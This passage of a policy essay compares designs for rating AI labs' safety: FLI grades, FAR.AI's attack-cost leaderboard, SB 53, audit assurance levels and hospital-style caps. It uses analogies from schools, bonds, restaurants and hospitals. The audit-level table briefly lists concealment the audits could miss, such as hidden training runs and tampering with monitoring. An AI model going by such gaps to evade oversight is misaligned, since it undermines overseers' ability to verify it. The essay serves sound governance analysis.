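FAR.AI also published a ranking, the AI Security Leaderboard, alongside the floor. Its researchers ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable way past each one's safeguards. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI could give only a minimum cost for the two models that withstood every attack, so the ranking shows little about which of them is better. This compression at the top comes from the limits of the test. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences improve, and it keeps some of its attacks private, which makes it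 harder for a lab to prepare only for the test.

Before this, there was little to measure safeguards against. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, describes a field with no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how much stronger they should get as models improve. Exact scores alone don't fill that gap. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse, and two models released in November 2026 scored 1.4% and 5.7%. A customer can see which number is lower, but needs a minimum standard to know whether either is low enough.

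### Effort gathers near the line

In the cut-off model, a single pass mark motivates the labs near it and hardly any others. Chicago's public schools provide real-world evidence of this effect. From 2002 the federal No Child Left Behind Act judged schools by how many pupils scored at or above a "proficient" mark, and the city had introduced a similar system in 1996. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found that after each reform, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the ability range, but not among the weakest. The mark was stricter for some year groups than for others, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention to whichever pupils were close to it.

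Suppose a school is judged on how many pupils pass, the pass mark is 60, and each hour of extra teaching raises one pupil's mark by two. Twenty hours will take one pupil from 20 to 60, or five pupils from 52 to 60. Both choices add 40 marks in total, but the second produces five new passes instead of one. A pupil already on 70 gets no extra teaching either way.

A lab is more like the school in this example than like a pupil, at least when a rater applies many pass/fail criteria at once. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for instance, has 100 yes-or-no indicators. A lab that wants to raise its score quickly will work on the indicators it almost meets, since partial progress on a hard one earns no points.

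Raters can write rules that reward progress. From 2002, Florida's formula for grading schools gave credit for the progress of the weakest readers, which may be why its F schools paid more attention to pupils who were behind. A rater of AI labs could similarly publish how far each failing lab has moved since the last edition, which is already possible with FLI's scores.

### Disclosure laws as floors

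California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are pass/fail tests with legal force. A large developer must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents on time, or it breaks the law. SB 53 also requires smaller developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework.

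These laws mostly set a minimum standard for disclosure. They list the subjects a framework must cover but let the developer decide how strict its precautions are. The developers with the best and worst frameworks on SaferAI's scale could both meet a duty to publish, and the laws don't reward an excellent framework.

An excellent framework may even be riskier to publish, because SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, and a company that promises less has fewer commitments it could break. SaferAI gives marks for commitments that outsiders can check, so a measurable threshold for stopping work on a model earns a lab points from SaferAI but creates legal exposure under SB 53. It's hard to know how much weight the labs' lawyers give this, but it is a plausible reason why FLI gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same advice about measurable thresholds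 twice in a row.

Legal floors have a clear advantage over grades because a developer can take less comfort in failing when others fail too. If every large developer broke SB 53, each would still face its own fine, though a regulator with a small staff might not pursue them all, and the maximum of $1 million per violation isn't much to a large lab. Meta's planned reporting system for staff is probably one result of this legal pressure.

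### Four levels of assurance

A tiered scheme sets a series of increasingly strict minimum standards. Brundage and colleagues propose four tiers for audits of AI companies, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table shows what an outsider could conclude from a clean result at each level.

| Level | Time and access | What a clean result would mean | What it couldn't rule out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
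| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, using the model much as a customer's software would | The auditors found no glaring problems in one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and some access to the model's inner workings | In the areas examined, the company ran the tests it described and followed its own rules | Problems outside those areas, hidden training runs, skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
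| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and authority to examine anything | Auditors can see all major training runs and releases, and would catch most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company is complying, even on the assumption that it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

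The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for now. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, which gives some evidence about the model but very little about the company. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use, and so could catch a company that reported only its best results. An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss this.

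Brundage and colleagues think every developer of highly capable AI should have at least an AAL-1 audit, and the leading few should soon move up to AAL-2. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 audits could be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They have treaties in mind for AAL-4, such as an agreement between the US and China that each side would need to verify.

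The levels are grades of the audit, but a reader could easily mistake them for grades of the lab. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Suppose one lab has an AAL-1 audit with no bad findings, and another has an AAL-3 audit that found weak protection against theft. A customer who sees only "Level 1" and "Level 3" would pick the second lab. Most published results will probably be favourable, because auditors and companies work together and a company can fix problems before the results come out. The mistake would therefore often be harmless, but it would do harm when the findings are bad and customers need a warning.

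Security levels, by contrast, grade the protection itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes Security Level 5 as a posture that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. A lab could reach a high security level without any outside check, or a low one that a thorough audit has confirmed. A label that gave both the security level and how thoroughly it was checked, such as "Security Level 3, confirmed at AAL-2", would be clumsy but hard to misread.

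An assurance scale therefore mainly rewards a lab for letting auditors see more. A lab with good practices has a reason to pay for a deeper audit, because it can then prove claims that its rivals can only assert. A lab with something to hide has a reason to stop at AAL-1 unless customers or governments insist on more. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audits into their purchasing rules. The public will also learn much more from Illinois's annual audits if they resemble AAL-2 than if they resemble AAL-1.

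Results also expire under their scheme, unlike letter grades. FLI's grades stand for about six months, whatever a lab releases in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to drop automatically when one of them changes materially. This would be difficult because there is no consensus on what counts as a material change, and AI companies update their products far more often than aircraft makers do.

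Tiers penalize weaknesses more than averages do, as Alder's missing level showed in the class of invented labs. This makes sense when a single gap can undo everything else, as with theft of a model's weights. But labs get no public credit for partial progress toward a level. If a level has ten requirements, a lab that goes from meeting six to nine looks the same to the public until it meets the tenth. A rater could soften this by publishing how many requirements each lab has met.

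### What markets learned when Moody's split its grades

The number of steps in a scale also affects how much the audience learns. This is usually hard to test because a rater that changes its scale tends to change its opinions at the same time. Moody's came close to a clean experiment on 26 April 1982, when it refined its scale for the first time in 73 years (Liu, Seyyed and Smith, 1999, *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes*). It divided most of its broad letter grades into three, so a company with an A now had an A1, A2 or A3.

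*The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (Kliger and Sarig, 2000) studies Moody's refinement of its ratings because Moody's refined them all at once, without warning and without any change in the borrowers' underlying risk. If investors already knew everything Moody's knew, the refinement shouldn't have moved prices.

When the new grade was better than investors had expected, the company's bonds rose in value and its shares fell. When it was worse, the reverse happened. The company's total value didn't change. Liu and colleagues found a matching change in the yields on bonds that received a lower rating.

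Good news for lenders can be bad news for shareholders. Suppose a company owes $100 million and its assets will be worth $120 million on average. If the business is steady, the assets will be worth either $110 million or $130 million, so lenders always get their $100 million and shareholders get $20 million on average. If the business is risky, the assets will be worth either $70 million or $170 million. Lenders then get $85 million on average and shareholders get $35 million, because shareholders keep all the gains and lenders share the losses. A finer grade that reveals the business to be steady therefore moves $15 million from shareholders to lenders, while the total stays at $120 million.

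So the old broad grades had left out information that professional investors cared about and hadn't worked out for themselves. This supports FLI's use of pluses and minuses, with two reservations. Bond traders act on small differences every day, but most of the journalists and managers who read FLI's index don't. Moody's also had decades of practice and a long record of defaults to learn from, and FLI has nothing comparable.

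Finer grades help only if the rater can measure differences that small. Suppose two labs deserve exactly the same score, but each published score has a random error of typically 0.1 points. On a scale of plain letters, each a full point wide, the labs would get different grades about 11% of the time. With pluses and minuses, each step a third of a point wide, that rises to 34%, or 58% if the typical error were 0.2. The finer scale also catches more real differences. If scores were exact, two labs 0.3 points apart would get different grades 90% of the time on the finer scale and 30% on the plain one. The extra steps are probably worth having if the error is near 0.1, but if it is near 0.2, a one-step gap is weak evidence that the labs really differ.

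### Restaurants with an A in the window

Restaurant hygiene grades show what can happen to a short scale over time. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Within weeks the county had voted to make restaurants display the result of their latest inspection. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant below 70 got no letter, and its card showed the number instead. (The card therefore gave more detail at the bottom than at the top, the reverse of FLI's letters, with their wide F band.)

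*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that the restaurant grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut the number of people admitted to hospital with food-related illnesses by 20%. Before the cards, restaurants' revenue had not responded to hygiene scores. Afterward, it was about 5% higher with an A than with a B. The drop in hospital admissions made the study famous, because higher scores might only have meant that inspectors had become more lenient.

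Other researchers dispute this result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, replicated it with the original years, 1995 to 1999, then extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer record showed that Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before the cards were introduced, and that Los Angeles's hospital admissions had been falling since a peak in 1994. Ho and colleagues ran the same test on Southern Californian counties that hadn't changed their restaurant grading and found the same "effect". They didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

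In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original conclusion, finding that illness had fallen in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California, most clearly the centre and north. But they accepted that the difference was statistically insignificant against the rest of Southern California, which is the comparison that matters if a regional outbreak was fading. The evidence that the cards made anyone healthier is therefore weak, but there is still good evidence that customers paid attention to them, which is what the AI raters depend on.

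Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, notes that Jin and Leslie's own Los Angeles data showed a spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Some restaurants may have aimed for 90 and stopped there, but inspectors also seem to have raised borderline scores to 90. Owners who disliked their grade could pay for a second inspection.

Ho's study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places found problems well beyond a single cut-off. In San Diego, one of the first places in the US to grade restaurants, nearly all restaurants held an A. Ho calls this grade inflation. It is certainly compression, but it is inflation only if the kitchens hadn't improved to match. Either way, the grade cards help customers very little. Suppose 50 of 1,000 restaurants have dirty kitchens and inspectors withhold the A from only ten, all of them dirty. Avoiding those ten lowers a customer's chance of eating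 from a dirty kitchen from 5% to about 4%.

New York's grades varied more, but inspectors scored so inconsistently that a good result was a poor predictor of how clean the restaurant would be later. After the city introduced letter grades in 2010, inspectors spent more of their time on disputes over grades and less on the restaurants with the worst hazards. Ho found no discernible fall in foodborne illness. A rater of nine labs has far less inspecting to do, but it could have the same problem if its staff spent most of their time arguing with a lab that was 0.02 points short of a C+.

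San Diego's scale had effectively become a pass/fail mark that almost everybody passed. The same could happen to a safety certificate for AI labs, particularly if the labs paid for it, since the models of Lizzeri and of DeMarzo and colleagues both point towards simple certificates that are easy to pass. A low pass mark would still be useful if the one lab with no safeguards failed, but it would no longer give the other eight a reason to improve.

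### The four designs compared

The table below assumes that a rater publishes only the letter, the pass/fail mark or the tier. Publishing the underlying scores as well gives labs in the middle of a band a reason to improve. Raters can also combine designs, as FAR.AI did when it set a floor for the weakest models and ranked the rest.

| Design | Who gains from improving | When every lab fails | When every lab passes | Ease of gaming |
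|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, fixed standard | Most labs, since most are near some cut-off, but few inside a wide F band | Legislators get a clear message, while customers can't tell labs apart | Grades bunch at the top until the rater re-baselines | Moderate: better paperwork can raise a grade, and reviewers can grow lenient |
| Curve | Labs close behind or just ahead of a rival, but not a clear leader | Nobody can tell, because the best lab still gets an A | Nobody can tell, because the worst lab still gets an F | Low for paperwork that every lab improves equally, but labs can all ease off together |
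| Pass/fail | Labs close to the line | The case for regulation is strong, but a near miss looks like a hopeless case | The floor holds, and no lab has a reason to go further until the rater raises it | High near the line, where one lenient judgment changes the result |
| Tiers | Labs missing only one or two requirements for the next level | No lab has a level, but the published requirements show what each one lacks | All hold the top level until the rater adds another above it | Low for hiding a weakness behind strengths, but high if a written policy is enough to meet a requirement |

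## How do the choice of measures and their weights shape what labs work on?

Under any grading design, someone has to decide what to measure and how much each measure counts. A lab that wants a better grade will look for the work that adds the most points for the least money, which may not be the work that improves safety the most.

Economists call this the multitask problem, after a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. They studied a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to spend more time on the tested skills and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing. If the neglected work matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat salary.

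Suppose a lab has 20 safety staff, of whom ten write reports for outsiders and ten work on keeping control of future models. A rater can read the reports but can't judge the control work, so only the reports earn points. If the lab moves five people from control work to writing reports, its grade goes up, but the lab may well be less safe.

This depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same people. If the lab hires five extra writers instead, the control team loses nobody. Some measured work also helps the unmeasured kind, since a lab that has to publish its test results has to run the tests first.

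Compensatory scoring makes the problem worse because it lets gains in one area offset losses in an unrelated one at a fixed rate. On a plain average of six domains, a lab that drops from a C to an F in one domain gets its old score back by rising from a C to a B in two others. This is true whichever domains are involved, although whether the trade is fair depends on the domains.

### How US hospitals get their stars

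American hospitals have lived with a compensatory rating since 2016. CMS, the agency behind the dialysis stars, gives each hospital an overall rating of one to five stars. The current method works like this:

1. CMS sorts its quality measures into five groups: mortality, safety of care (such as infections and surgical complications), readmissions, patient experience, and timely and effective care.
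2. It puts the measures on a common scale and takes a simple average within each group.
3. It combines the group scores, with a weight of 22% for each of the first four groups and 12% for the last. If a hospital has no score in a group, CMS spreads that group's weight over the others.
4. It divides hospitals into three peer groups, depending on whether they have at least three measures in three, four or all five of the groups. A hospital with fewer than three such groups gets no rating, and one of its groups must be mortality or safety.
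5. Within each peer group, an algorithm called k-means clustering sorts the combined scores into five clusters, which become the stars. It moves the boundaries until every hospital is closer to the average of its own cluster than to the average of any other. Scores of 1, 2, 8, 9 and 15, sorted into three clusters, would give 1 and 2, then 8 and 9, then 15 alone.

Clustering lets the share of hospitals at each star level vary, unlike a strict curve, but the boundaries between levels still shift as hospitals' scores change. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), a presentation for hospitals, explains that a hospital can lose a star because its peers improved. A hospital can also move to a different peer group and be compared with different hospitals. In 2026 CMS added five measures from outpatient surveys, and these alone moved 98 hospitals from the lowest peer group to the middle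 one.

Ratings still move a lot from year to year. Of the 2,853 hospitals that CMS rated in both 2025 and 2026, 53% kept the same number of stars, 29% gained at least one and 18% lost at least one. About one in twenty moved by two stars or more. Some of these hospitals must really have changed, but the new measures and moving boundaries also contributed.

### Five stars to three at Rush

Until 2021, CMS used a much less stable method. It weighted the measures in each group with a *latent variable model*, which assumes that one hidden quality drives them all, instead of taking a simple average. The model gave more weight to measures that moved more closely with the others, on the assumption that they better reflected the hidden quality.

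In 2018, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago had five stars. Its administrators learned from a preview of the July ratings that it had dropped to three, although the data showed improvement in many areas. Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings* traces the drop to the group of safety measures. Most of that group's weight had been on PSI-90, an index of patient safety incidents. In the new data the correlations had shifted, and most of the weight moved to complications from hip and knee surgery, which affect far fewer patients.

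Rush's own analysts found that a single measure made up about 98% of a hospital's safety score, according to *CMS star ratings miscalculated*. Safety counted for 22% of the overall rating, so more than a fifth of a hospital's rating could depend on one measure. Suppose a hospital is one point better than average on patient safety incidents and one point worse on hip and knee complications. If the 98% weight moves from the first measure to the second, the hospital's safety score falls from 0.96 to −0.96 with no change in its care. With a simple average, the score would be zero before and after.

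CMS disputed Rush's findings, according to Hospital Peer Review's *Medical center says CMS star ratings miscalculated*, and Rush had an interest in the outcome. But CMS postponed the release, and when it published modified ratings in February 2019, PSI-90 was dominant again and Rush had four stars. At the same time, CMS asked for comments on replacing the model with "an explicit approach", such as an average of measure scores, according to Modern Healthcare's *CMS considers tossing hospital star-rating methodology*. It made that change in 2021, when it also introduced the peer groups.

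Dan Adelman, a Chicago Booth professor, compared the old method to a teacher who announces how much the homework and the exams count only after the term has ended, and who might change the answer every term. Hospitals couldn't tell where to direct their efforts, and a hospital could improve on every measure and still lose a star. Adelman proposed a method in which a hospital that improves always scores higher, with weights calculated separately for each hospital based on how many patients each measure affects.

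An advantage of the latent variable model was that nobody at CMS had to choose the weights. A simple average is also a choice of weights, since it counts a rare surgical complication as much as a common infection, but hospitals know those weights in advance and can argue with them.

### A cap for unsafe hospitals

Even with stable weights, a hospital's good scores on other measures could hide poor safety. With safety weighted at 22%, a hospital one point below average on safety needs to be only 0.28 points above average on everything else to be average overall. Some hospitals in the worst quarter for safety had five stars.

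In November 2025, CMS announced that it would stop this in two stages (CMS, 2025). From 2026, a hospital in the lowest quarter on safety can't get more than four stars. This rule is *non-compensatory*, meaning that high scores on other measures, such as patient satisfaction, can't make up for the low safety score.

The cap changed very little. In 2026 it kept 15 hospitals, or 0.5% of those rated, from getting five stars, while 385 got them. So fewer than one in 25 of the hospitals that would otherwise have earned five stars were in the worst quarter for safety. The cap also gave no new incentive to a two-star hospital with poor safety, because it only affected hospitals that would otherwise have earned five stars.

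Under the plan for 2027, CMS replaces the cap with a deduction that takes a star from every hospital in the lowest quarter on safety, unless it has only one. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reports the agency's estimates from 2024 data, in which the cap would have affected 14 of 2,847 hospitals and the deduction 459, about one in six. The details for 2027 may differ from this plan, because CMS (2026) proposed another update in July to emphasise safety in the star ratings. The proposal was part of its annual payment rule for outpatient care, which it finalised in early November.

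Both stages apply only to hospitals with at least three safety measures. In 2026 that excluded 844 of the 3,203 rated hospitals (about a quarter), most of them small. CMS can accept this because hospitals generally can't choose which data it collects. AI labs can mostly choose what to disclose, so a similar exemption would reward the labs that disclose least.

ASHE (2019), part of the American Hospital Association, urged CMS to drop the overall rating and instead rate hospitals on specific conditions or topics. Strong scores in one area could then no longer offset weak scores in another. But patients who wanted a single answer would have to combine the ratings themselves or trust a newspaper to do it.

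### The cheapest way to a better grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) averages its six domain grades, so raising a grade by a full letter in any domain adds about 0.17 to a lab's overall score. If a reviewer weights all the indicators in a domain equally, each indicator counts for less in domains that have more of them. An indicator in existential safety, which has four, counts for 4.2% of the overall score, while one in information sharing, which has ten, counts for 1.7%.

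These implied weights can shift by accident, as the weights did at CMS. In the previous edition, four of the seven indicators for current harms were safety benchmarks. When FLI added indicators on incidents and military use, the benchmarks' implied share of the domain fell from 57% to 44%.

Points look easiest to earn in the information sharing domain. Five of its ten indicators depend on whether a lab has signed something or filled in a form: the G7's reporting questionnaire, the EU's code of practice, the 2024 Seoul commitments, FLI's own survey, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Other indicators in this domain and in governance depend on whether a lab has published a document, such as its *system prompts*, the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything.

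The table estimates how far paperwork alone could raise the grades of five of the nine labs. It assumes that reviewers weight a domain's indicators equally and give an A, worth 4.0, for an item that earned nothing before. For a first safety framework, it assumes a gain of 1.15 points, which is what Meta and xAI each gained in 2025.

| Lab | Score and grade | Domain points needed for next grade | Paperwork | Most it could add, in domain points | New score and grade |
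|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28, C | 0.12 | Publish system prompts | 0.40 | 2.35, C+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88, D- | 0.72 | Publish a whistleblowing policy | 1.00 | 1.05, D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87, D- | 0.78 | Publish a whistleblowing policy | 1.00 | 1.04, D |
| xAI | 0.65, F | 0.30 | Answer FLI's survey | 0.40 | 0.72, D- |
| Mistral | 0.33, F | 2.22 | Publish a safety framework, system prompts and a description of how its models should behave; answer the survey; file the G7 report | 2.75 | 0.79, D- |

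None of these steps would change a model. xAI could in principle rise out of the F band by returning a questionnaire, and the survey's instructions let companies skip any question they find difficult or inconvenient.

Raising a grade in existential safety takes far more work. FLI's list of research relevant to extreme risks from 2023 to May 2026 has 46 publications from Anthropic, which received a D+, 40 from Google DeepMind, which received a D, and 28 from OpenAI, which received a D+. Reviewers said these three scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Meta had nine publications and received an F. Even a C requires a strategy with "limited technical or measurable safeguards". Going from a D+ to a C+ in existential safety would add 0.17, the same as going from a D to a C in information sharing.

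The table gives upper limits, and reviewers seem to award fewer points than that. Z.ai meets three of the five sign-or-submit indicators and Alibaba Cloud meets none, yet both got a D for information sharing. Mistral meets two and got a D-. Reviewers seem to care more about the other half of the domain. In the safety frameworks domain, companies without a framework got a little credit for signing commitments to write one, and a reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic". Paperwork can also have practical effects. A whistleblowing policy that the company follows makes it easier for staff to report a danger, and signing the EU code brings duties that Meta declined to take on.

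Anthropic has few easy points left to earn. It already publishes its system prompts and a description of how its models should behave, and it meets every sign-or-submit indicator except the superintelligence statement. It needs another 0.24 domain points for a B-. It could earn them with a human uplift trial, an experiment that tests whether a model helps people do something dangerous that they couldn't otherwise do. No lab ran one on the flagship model that FLI assessed. The trial is one of six indicators in risk assessment, so a good one could add up to 0.67 domain points, and Anthropic needs only a little over a third of that. The index therefore does reward the leading lab for difficult work, at least until it reaches the next cut-off.

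FLI's loose weights make all such calculations uncertain. Adelman's complaint about CMS applies to FLI too, since a lab can't know before the grades come out whether reviewers will care more about audits or uplift trials. But Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer showed in 2018 that vague weights can reduce gaming. A worker who dislikes risk and doesn't know which task will count most will do some of each. Seven reviewers with private weights may have a similar effect on a lab, provided it believes that real work has a better chance than paperwork of raising its grade.

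### Regrading the labs with a cap

FLI could borrow the cap from the hospitals. Existential safety is the weakest domain, or tied for weakest, for all nine labs, so a cap based on the weakest domain would in practice be based on existential safety. The table applies three versions of the cap to the July 2026 grades, counting each domain letter at its value on FLI's scale, so one full letter above an F is a D.

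| Lab | Published grade | Weakest domain | At most one letter above it | At most one step above it | No higher than it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | C+ | C- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C | D+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | F | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | F |
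| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F |

The loosest version resembles the hospitals' four-star cap and changes only Meta's grade, but it would still change labs' incentives. Anthropic's C+ is already at its limit, so to earn a B- it would have to raise its existential safety grade to a C- as well as improve its paperwork. OpenAI could still reach a C+ by publishing its system prompts, because its limit is also a C+.

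Capping grades at one step above the weakest domain brings all nine grades down to a C- or lower. Anthropic and OpenAI could then raise their grades only through existential safety, which would recreate the multitask problem in reverse. A lab that stopped publishing its system prompts or cut its bug bounties would keep its grade until its average fell below the cap.

The strictest version gives six labs an F, including Meta and Mistral, even though Meta scores four times as high. Raters should try to avoid this compression at the bottom of the scale.

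Caps also magnify noise. If four reviewers grade existential safety and one of them lowers a lab's grade by one step, the domain score drops by about 0.1. Under averaging, this lowers the lab's overall score by less than 0.02. Under a tight cap, it can lower the overall result by a whole grade if the domain score is near a cut-off. CMS reduces this problem by requiring at least three safety measures, and FLI could do something similar by sending its capped domain to all seven reviewers.

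The loose cap seems the best of the three. It leaves today's grades almost intact and prevents a lab from reaching a B while it has no serious plan for controlling its most capable models. FLI should tie the cap to a fixed standard, though. CMS ties its cap to the lowest quarter, and with six labs on an F, that rule would pick out two of them over tiny differences in score.

### Objections to what the raters measure

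Mistral objects to the treatment of open models, whose weights anyone can download. It argued to Axios that its business customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also sees open models as a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

Some of FLI's indicators favour closed models. One covers whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which a company can hardly do once anyone can download the weights. Another covers watermarks, which are easier to remove from an open model. But those are only two of the nine indicators in current harms. If reviewers had given Mistral an A for both instead of nothing, its overall score would have risen by 0.15, to 0.48, which is still an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release weights, and each got a C- in current harms.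 In its evidence sheets for existential safety, FLI counts open weights in a lab's favour because outside researchers can study the model directly.

Mistral has a better case about what the index leaves out. FLI lists concentration of power, the harm that open models are supposed to reduce, among those its benchmarks don't capture. But counting it wouldn't make up for Mistral's lack of a safety framework or for leaders whom reviewers found consistently dismissive of extreme risks.

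A more serious problem is that FLI cannot check what the labs tell it. It acknowledges that it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation. It also warns that its approach may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the index rewards labs for how they describe their work instead of for the work itself.

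FLI's best defence is to consider outside evidence alongside a lab's own documents. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing an agreement that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from disparaging it, with fines of $50,000 per breach. On current harms, reports that xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexualised images of children contributed to xAI's F. Such evidence has its own bias, because it depends on a journalist or a court taking an interest. FLI found no reported whistleblowing incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about whether that deserved any credit.

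SaferAI's scores are more exposed because they rest only on written promises, so a lab can outscore one that does more simply by promising more. SaferAI can reply that commitments, unlike records of past practice, cover models that don't exist yet, and that laws such as SB 53 now make some commitments enforceable. Both replies are reasonable, but they support using its score alongside evidence about practice, as FLI does.

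Another objection is that the choice of domains reflects the raters' worries. Axios points out that FLI has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. FLI notes that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover existential safety. If FLI dropped the existential safety domain, Anthropic would score between 2.85 and 2.93 and get a B-, and OpenAI would get a C+. Anthropic's score is a range because FLI published only letter grades for the domains in July 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta would keep their grades. If FLI instead counted the domain twice, Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their grades, while Google DeepMind would fall to a C- and Meta to a D.

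The top four labs keep the same order in every case, so their ranking doesn't depend on FLI's concern about existential risk. The headline result that no lab has earned a B does depend on that concern. Readers who think these risks are remote can reasonably treat Anthropic as a B- lab, while those who think they are the main reason to rate AI companies may find even a C+ too generous.

Stein-Perlman defended AI Lab Watch's scores by arguing that imperfect numbers are better than none. The multitask model suggests that this is true if labs add staff to do the measured work, or if that work also improves their unmeasured work. The numbers do harm if labs move people away from more valuable work that nobody can see. If a lab gains little from a good grade, both the harm and the benefit are small. That would change if a government made a minimum grade a condition of its contracts, because labs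 would then have a strong reason to look for the points that take the least work.
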